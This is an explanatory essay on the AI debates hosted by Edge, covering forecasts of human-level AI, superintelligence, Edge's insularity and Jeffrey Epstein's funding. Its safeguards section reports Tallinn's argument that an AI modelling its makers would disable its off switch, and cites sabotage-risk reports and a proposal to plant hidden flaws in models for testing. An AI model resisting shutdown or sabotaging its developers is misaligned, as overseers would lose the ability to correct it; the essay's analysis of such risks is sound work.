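The comment soon disappeared, but a screenshot spread through Reddit. In the forum thread *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, one reader guessed that a crank had emailed Edge in Musk's name. Musk's spokespeople confirmed that he wrote the comment, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, but said he had meant it as an email to Brockman, not for publication. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* gives the same explanation, and Bednar, writing for redOrbit, adds that Musk planned a longer post on the subject.

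Other reports attributed the mistake to Musk. Benson (2014), in *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us*, wrote that Musk had "accidentally made public" his views, while Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* reported that he posted the comment himself and that someone deleted it minutes later. The spokespeople's version fits better with how Edge worked. Brockman had just invited his contributors to send comments on Lanier, and an email from one of them on that subject would have been easy to mistake for a contribution. Musk isn't among the eighteen people on Lanier's page.

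Readers could not check the comment because its evidence was what Musk had seen in private. Then, in January, the people he had been watching wrote that human-level AI was not close.

### Whether superintelligence is possible and worth building

Hardly anyone on Edge argued that superintelligence was impossible in principle. Even at the 2019 event that Edge published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Chalmers and Dennett disagreed about something else. Chalmers argued that superintelligence was possible because all the minds that have ever existed fill only a tiny part of the space of possible minds. Dennett agreed that conscious machines were possible, since people are in effect robots made of smaller robots, but he didn't expect to see any. He thought the world already had plenty of conscious agents and saw little point in making inferior ones.

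Dennett may be right about conscious machines, but that wouldn't make AI any safer, because a machine could drain a river for the sake of a harvest without being conscious.

Pinker made a broader version of the argument from motive, saying there would probably never be a sustained economic reason to match the whole human mind. He noted that the inventors of the car did not have to copy the horse, and that a device that predicts epidemics does not need to attract a mate. Russell disagreed about the economic incentive, recalling Bill Gates's remark that solving machine learning would be worth ten Microsofts, about $4 trillion at the time. Joscha Bach, in an essay that MIRI excerpted, predicted that general machines would be fairly cheap once they were feasible, and that corporations and governments would have to use them or fail.

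Events have favoured Russell and Bach. Pinker was right that nobody would pay for a machine that avoids rotten meat, but a general system can do many kinds of paid work without copying a person, and companies now compete to build such systems. Only an actual superintelligence would settle whether one is possible, because its continued absence could not show that it isn't.

### How fast AI would advance

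Musk has made other forecasts since 2014. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2024), which noted that his predictions are often premature, especially for products he sells.

| Forecast | Content | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, November 2014 | Risk of "something seriously dangerous" within 5 years, 10 at most | Both dates have passed; too vague to score |
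| AI scientists, in the survey that Muehlhauser cited | Human-level AI: 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2070 | Two of the three dates are still to come |
| Pinker, January 2015 | Progress "hype-defyingly slow"; human-level AI 15 to 25 years off, "just as it always has been" | Wrong about the pace that followed; 2030 to 2040 is still ahead |
| Hassabis and colleagues, January 2015 | Human-level AI needs a generation of researchers | Open; "a generation" has no fixed end |
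| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | The date has passed; no agreed test of "smarter" |

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with Pinker's description, but it doesn't prove Musk's 2014 comment right either. If he was predicting a catastrophe, it had not happened by November 2024. He may have meant only that a risk would exist, but he didn't say how large it would be or how to recognise it, so almost any outcome would fit his comment.

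The survey is easier to judge because it contains probabilities, though one outcome can't refute it. Linear interpolation between its first two dates puts the scientists' estimate at about a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030. If it does arrive by then, they will have been surprised but not absurdly wrong. MIRI's Muehlhauser, who expected the greatest risks to be several decades away, would be more wrong, but an early arrival would also strengthen his case for starting safety research at once. Hassabis seems to have changed his view too. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) promoted a June interview with him by saying that he thinks we are in the "foothills" of the singularity.

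Yudkowsky would still have worried about advanced AI if he had expected it to be decades away. Borrowing an analogy from Russell, he said that nobody would carry on as usual if aliens radioed that they would land in sixty years.

Kahneman's 2018 note to the Morris conference is a good guide to reading these forecasts. His teacher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, asked in the 1950s whether computers would ever understand language, said "never", then immediately explained that he meant at least fifty years. Kahneman wrote on Edge that statements about what AI "cannot do" are trivial if they describe the present and undefended if they cover the next thirty years. He reminded the debunkers that two brilliant people had brought on an AI winter by proving what a one-layer perceptron, a very simple neural network, could not do. Lanier blamed AI winters on overpromising. If Kahneman is right, a correct proof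 about a weak machine can also cause one when people assume it applies to stronger machines.

The dispute about speed would be easier to settle if both sides named a task, a standard and a date in advance. The term "human-level" specifies none of these, so two people could look at the same models today and disagree about whether the event in the survey has already happened.

### Whether safeguards can improve step by step

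Pinker expected people to learn from each version of a machine before building the next. In a talk on Edge, Tallinn agreed that most technology improves this way, but he thought the method would fail once an autonomous system could model its makers well enough to work out that it has an off switch. The system would then have a reason to disable the switch, and its makers might not get the chance to build a better version. Such a system lacks what researchers call corrigibility, the property of letting people correct it.

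Some recent evidence comes from the risk reports of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and from reviews of those reports by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still support the old rating.

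The change is small, and Anthropic was judging its own models. Still, it is the opposite of what Pinker expected, which was that people would use what they learned from each version to make the next one safer.

A low rating also doesn't explain why a system is safe. If it is safe mostly because it is weak, each improvement makes it less safe, and the people improving it have to be able to tell when it is close to becoming dangerous.

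Pinker's side can fairly point to cases where outsiders inspect AI companies' work and the companies correct it for the next version, more or less as Pinker predicted. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and development, and expected the company to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally.

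These agents also bring Dietterich's fourth step much closer, because they work with some autonomy inside the companies that design the next generation of AI. He thought it easy to limit what a new system may use, but he added the condition that people should not grant autonomy to systems they don't understand and can't control. A company that rates the risk from misaligned models as low but doesn't rule it out can't be sure it meets that condition.

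Developers could test the step-by-step view by planting a hidden flaw in a model, asking a separate team to find it, and repeating the exercise with each stronger model. A long run of successes would be good evidence for Pinker, and failures would support Tallinn and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky could still answer any run of successes by saying that the models were too weak to deceive anyone who was looking, so his claim that people may have to get it right the first time could not be tested beforehand.

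## Whether Edge was elitist and insular

Brockman decided who could take part in these arguments, and critics say he favoured his clients and friends, included few women, and preferred famous people to those who knew the subject. Since 2019 they have also objected to his main donor, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

### Clients and friends

In a column about the 2015 question, Gopnik disclosed that Brockman represented her. Another contributor, Sheizaf Rafaeli, told his readers that many of the respondents were close friends of Brockman's. Edge reprinted both pieces under the question, so it wasn't hiding the connection. The last respondent listed is Katinka Matson, Brockman's wife and business partner.

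An agent gains when his authors become better known. Evgeny Morozov, a writer on the politics of technology whose own agent was Brockman's son, wrote in *Jeffrey Epstein's Intellectual Enabler* (The New Republic, August 2019) that other literary agencies didn't mix clients with billionaires to this extent. He doubted that Brockman's agency would have been so powerful without Edge. The annual question also earned money. BuzzFeed News examined the foundation's tax filings and found about $1.48 million in income from book contracts between 2005 and 2017. That money went to the foundation, so it isn't evidence that Brockman profited personally.

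Even Morozov conceded that Brockman's authors were under no pressure to take part. Morozov answered the annual question himself from 2010 to 2013, then stopped because Brockman insisted that contributors keep away from politics. That rule could have narrowed the AI debate more than any favouritism towards clients, because who owns the machines and who regulates them are political questions. But Brockman can't have applied it strictly to AI, since he published Lanier's talk, which was largely about who profits from the technology.

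Edge was also close to the press. Kreye answered the 2015 question, and his newspaper printed a selection of the answers. Edge's page for the question also quotes praise from the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks and from Ian McEwan, who later spoke at the AI conference. Brooks had attended Edge's 2011 dinner and was the only media representative among twenty guests named in Edge's photographs, according to a BuzzFeed report excerpted in Hot Air's *Founders of Google, Amazon, Tesla dined with Epstein after his sex-offense conviction* (2019). Both men may well have meant what they wrote, but readers of the page couldn't tell that some of the praise came from Edge's guests.

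Edge's invitation-only format weakened the debate. Muehlhauser wrote the most detailed reply to the 2014 thread, but he was not one of its commentators and published on MIRI's website. But Brockman did invite Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Tallinn to answer the 2015 question, when AI risk was still a small cause. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put MIRI's annual budget at about $1 million and found that mainstream computer scientists had until recently paid little attention to these risks. If Brockman had cared only about prestige, he would have had little reason to invite MIRI's researchers.

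### The number of women

BuzzFeed News called Edge "largely a boys club", because 80% of the more than 900 contributors on its website in 2019 were male. The share of men was even higher in the AI debates. Pamela McCorduck was the only woman among the eighteen commentators on Lanier. Two of the fifteen speakers at the conference were women, Gopnik and the art historian Caroline Jones, and all five people who sent a text instead of attending were men. The anthology added one more woman, the AI researcher Anca Dragan, judging by the manuscript in Epstein Exposed's *Deep Thinking* (2025), part of an online archive of official releases about Epstein.

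| Group | People | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All contributors on the website, 2019 | More than 900 | About 20% |
| Commentators on "The Myth of AI", 2014 | 18 | 1 |
| Authors answering the 2015 question | About 190 | About 30, judging by names |
| Speakers at the Possible Minds conference | 15 | 2 |
| Authors in the AI anthology | 25 | 3 |

A group of eighteen can include few women by chance. If Brockman had drawn it at random from a pool that was one-fifth women, it would have had one woman or none about one time in ten. Women also made up less than a fifth of the people in the conference and in the book, but these two counts aren't independent of each other, because Gopnik and Jones appear in both.

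Edge made a point of not restricting itself to AI researchers, so the fact that they are mostly men does not justify the anthology's gender imbalance, though it would justify one at a conference of AI researchers. Brockman could choose contributors from psychology, biology, history and the arts, and of the three women in the anthology, only Dragan worked in AI.

In *The billionaires' eugenics project*, Virginia Heffernan (2026), a journalist and former client of Brockman's who answered the 2015 question, claims that Edge actively excluded its women members from conferences and dinners. That is too sweeping, since Gopnik and Jones spoke at the conference and the planetary scientist Carolyn Porco attended a dinner, but Heffernan may be right that Brockman kept her away. Rushkoff, another former client, recalls taking the founder of an online literary magazine to a dinner in about 1999 or 2000.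 The host rebuked him for wasting his extra place on a lesbian, and Rushkoff understood that he should have brought an attractive young date to "raise the quotient". This is one man's memory from about 25 years ago, but it is a specific account of how the host valued women at the table.

Some evidence points the other way. The science writer Philip Ball harshly criticizes Edge in The New World's *Epstein and the moral rot of US public intellectuals*, but he notes that Brockman's emails show him resisting Epstein's suggestion that women lack the intellect for this world of ideas.

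### Fame and expertise

Bostrom made the complaint about expertise in his 2015 essay for Edge itself. He opened by saying that people form opinions about thinking machines too quickly, and that many senior intellectuals didn't know the recent work on superintelligence. He thought they tended to turn any complex new idea into a familiar cliché.

MIRI found 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers among the nearly 200 answers, about one in six. This figure is a poor measure of who knew the subject. It excludes Bostrom because he is a philosopher, although he had written the best-known book on the subject, and it includes a computer scientist who wrote about salt marshes. MIRI also warned against reading the list as a ranking, because psychologists, neuroscientists, physicists and economists have relevant knowledge too.

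A better test is whether specialists elsewhere had stronger arguments. GiveWell, which then ran the Open Philanthropy Project, had approached senior computer scientists and attended a conference to look for good reasons not to prepare for AI risk. It found the arguments in the Edge thread typical and largely unconvincing, and agreed with Russell that many critics had ignored the better arguments for worrying. GiveWell called its study shallow, and Muehlhauser worked there by then, though he didn't write his replies to the critics for GiveWell. But if GiveWell was right, its search is evidence against blaming Edge's guest list for the weak arguments, because specialists elsewhere had not supplied better ones.

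The publicity for the anthology exaggerated its contributors' background in AI. The publisher's notice at the front of the manuscript described them as 25 scientific minds who had been thinking about AI "for most of their careers". The 25 included a gallery director, an art historian and a biologist who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

That biologist, Venki Ramakrishnan, made the best case for breadth in his introduction to the conference. He wrote that nobody could foresee where AI would lead, so experts in the technology and broad thinkers from other fields should regularly assess it together. In his talk there, the political scientist Robert Axelrod said that teams with varied knowledge search for solutions more effectively, but that their members often use different words for the same concept, and researchers don't understand well how people overcome such barriers. Edge's contributors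 had this trouble with "thinking" and "intelligence".

The conference's breadth came at the expense of the argument about danger. Tallinn, Bostrom, Russell, Rees and Tegmark had all attended earlier Edge meetings but did not speak at the conference. Neither did Pinker and Dennett, two of the best-known sceptics, who had also attended earlier meetings, so it would be wrong to infer that Brockman had silenced one side. It is not known why any of them were missing.

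The book was more balanced and gave readers opposing views side by side. Tallinn's chapter, in which he warns of "a runaway process that will likely kill everyone", comes directly before Pinker's in the manuscript. Pinker writes in his that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless megalomaniacs". This doesn't quite answer Tallinn, because his argument doesn't depend on AI becoming megalomaniacal.

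### Epstein's money

Epstein was a financier who pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting a minor for prostitution and served thirteen months in jail. In July 2019 federal agents arrested him on sex trafficking charges, and he killed himself in custody that August.

A month later BuzzFeed News published its review of Edge's tax filings for 2001 to 2017. Foundations associated with Epstein had given $638,000 of the roughly $857,000 that Edge received in donations, or about three-quarters. Morozov had already published the $638,000 figure and reported that Epstein was the only donor in many of those years. The filings show no gifts from him between 2006 and 2008, then at least $50,000 a year from 2009 to 2011, after his conviction. His last gift was $30,000 in 2015, and Edge raised a total of $5,477 over the next two years.

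BuzzFeed News concluded that Edge could not have held its full range of events without Epstein's donations, and Edge's finances support this. The website and other running costs came to about $1.27 million, and travel, conferences and meetings to another $706,000. Book income and other donors would have covered the running costs, so Edge could still have published its essays, but the remaining $430,000 or so would have paid for only about three-fifths of the spending on events.

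Edge treated Epstein as a contributor as well as a donor. On the last day of 2010 Brockman invited him to answer the next annual question, according to an email catalogued in Epstein Exposed's *Jeffrey Epstein invited by literary agent John Brockman* (2025). Edge gave him a contributor's profile as a "financier and science philanthropist". A press release in the Justice Department's files, *World's Most Prestigious Think Tank Gets Backing*, announces his foundation's "substantial backing" and calls him an Edge member. Epstein evidently wanted people to know of his support, but Morozov doubted that many contributors knew how much of Edge's money came from him.

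### Epstein at the dinners

Edge showed Epstein in photographs of its 1999 and 2000 dinners and mentioned him in its account of the 2004 dinner. He also attended the March 2011 dinner, after his conviction, but Edge did not include him among the twenty guests it named. By September 2019 Edge had deleted the older photographs and his profile, and had changed a caption that mentioned him. Edge's pages are therefore not a reliable record of who attended its dinners.

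According to Byline Times' *Big Tech Helped Elon Musk Meet Jeffrey Epstein Four Times After Conviction* (2026), emails that the Justice Department released that year show that Brockman sent the final details of the 2011 dinner to all 27 guests, with Epstein openly listed seventh as a "Money Manager & Science Philanthropist". Brockman asked the guests to keep quiet about the dinner. Before another dinner in 2012 he asked Epstein to maintain "radio silence", and the instructions for a 2014 gathering in Vancouver were to keep it "off the search engines".

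Some guests had told BuzzFeed that they didn't know Epstein in 2011 or didn't remember him there. Byline Times considers the emailed guest list proof that their statements were false. The list proves that Brockman had told them who was coming, but people skim such emails, and some may not have recognised the name.

Brockman knew about the conviction. In 2013 he recommended Epstein to Morozov as "extremely bright and interesting" and added that he had "spent a year in jail in Florida". Rich guests' usual wish for privacy might explain some of the secrecy, but in June 2015 Brockman also warned Epstein that the founders of big companies would be unhappy if the press treated them as it had treated Prince Andrew, whom newspapers had photographed with Epstein. In the same exchange Epstein recalled that at the last minute the year before "the women said no Epstein", and asked whether it would happen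 again. Some women had evidently objected to the main donor's presence, but it is impossible to tell how many others stayed away because of him.

Being named in the files is not evidence of wrongdoing. Heffernan and Rushkoff are in them because Brockman copied Epstein into group emails, and Rushkoff never met Epstein. Byline Times states that nothing suggests the technology executives it names took part in Epstein's crimes or knew of them directly. Scientific American's *Why did Jeffrey Epstein cultivate famous scientists?* says there are no reports of wrongdoing at Edge's events.

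### Replies and reassessments

Brockman did not respond to BuzzFeed News in 2019 or to Scientific American in 2026. He also did not respond to Morozov, who noted that Brockman had been in poor health for some years. Few contributors protested at first. The science writer Carl Zimmer told Edge to remove his profile and writings, and the author Naomi Wolf left Brockman's agency.

Pinker offered the fullest defence, though he was defending scientists rather than Edge. He told Scientific American that he had disliked Epstein immediately and had flown on his plane in 2002 at Brockman's request. He said that scientists, universities and artists routinely court rich donors, very few of whom turn out to be "heinous psychopaths". This is a fair defence of people who met Epstein in 2002, but a weaker one of Brockman, who was still taking Epstein's money after 2008.

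The critics of 2026 objected to Edge's ideas as well as the money. Heffernan argues that over decades Edge's men came to share a philosophy in which nature had ordained them to exploit others. That may describe some members, but it doesn't fit the AI debate. Lanier attacked the owners of the largest computers for enriching themselves from other people's work, and Russell and Pinker disagreed about whether AI posed a problem.

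Rushkoff's narrower theory is that scientists who described people as machines running genetic code made it easier for powerful men to treat people as objects. That may explain why Epstein liked such scientists, but it isn't evidence for or against their account of the mind.

Ball commends Brockman's effort to put science at the centre of culture and says that many in his circle had no connection with Epstein. He criticises a determination to win instead of listening, and a habit of inventing "improbable futures from narrow 'rational' logic". Believers in machine takeover are an obvious target of the second criticism, and Lanier and Brooks had already said much the same about them on Edge.

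The science journalist John Horgan learned that Epstein had funded Edge and another platform Horgan contributed to. He criticizes himself most harshly, writing that he would probably have accepted an invitation to one of Epstein's parties and then written something snarky about him (Horgan (2026), in *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science*).

### Whether the money influenced the AI debate

The papers released by the US House Oversight Committee include the anthology's manuscript, under its working title *Deep Thinking*. Epstein Exposed catalogues it as document 016221, with 283 pages. The committee published 20,000 pages from Epstein's estate on 12 November 2025 (House Oversight Committee, *Oversight Committee Releases Additional Epstein Estate Documents*, 2025). On 16 October 2018, Brockman emailed Epstein the first review of the book, which by then had its final title (Brockman, *Enlightening,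 entertaining, and exciting*, 2018).

Brockman was therefore keeping Epstein informed about the AI project three years after Epstein's last recorded donation. But telling a former donor about a good review is ordinary courtesy, and having a manuscript doesn't mean Epstein had a say in it. Neither the tax filings nor the emails that Byline Times describes show him choosing an AI topic, selecting a contributor or changing a text.

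The dates also make it less likely that Epstein had a large influence. AI was a subject at Brockman's first meetings, long before Epstein's first recorded gift, and Edge's series of AI dinners began in 2016, after his last recorded gift. Byline Times reports that newly released emails show him funding Edge every year until 2018, which is hard to reconcile with the $5,477 that Edge declared for 2016 and 2017 together. He may have paid in a way that the foundation didn't record as a donation, but until someone publishes the amounts, it remains unclear whether he helped pay for the AI project.

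Epstein also gave money to at least three of the anthology's authors. He funded a $100,000 prize that Edge awarded to David Deutsch, who told BuzzFeed that the sponsor's name had meant nothing to him. After his 2008 conviction, Epstein gave $225,000 to Seth Lloyd's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He generously funded the work of the Harvard geneticist George Church, according to Heffernan. None of this is evidence that he influenced their essays.

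The historian of science Naomi Oreskes pointed out in Scientific American in 2020 that funders' interests often influence research even when scientists believe they have kept their standards. That is a good reason to look for Epstein's influence on Edge, which would most likely show in its choice of subjects. His best-known scientific interest was genetics and human behaviour, so an investigator would do better to start with Edge's events on those topics than with its essays on AI, whose contributors took opposite sides.
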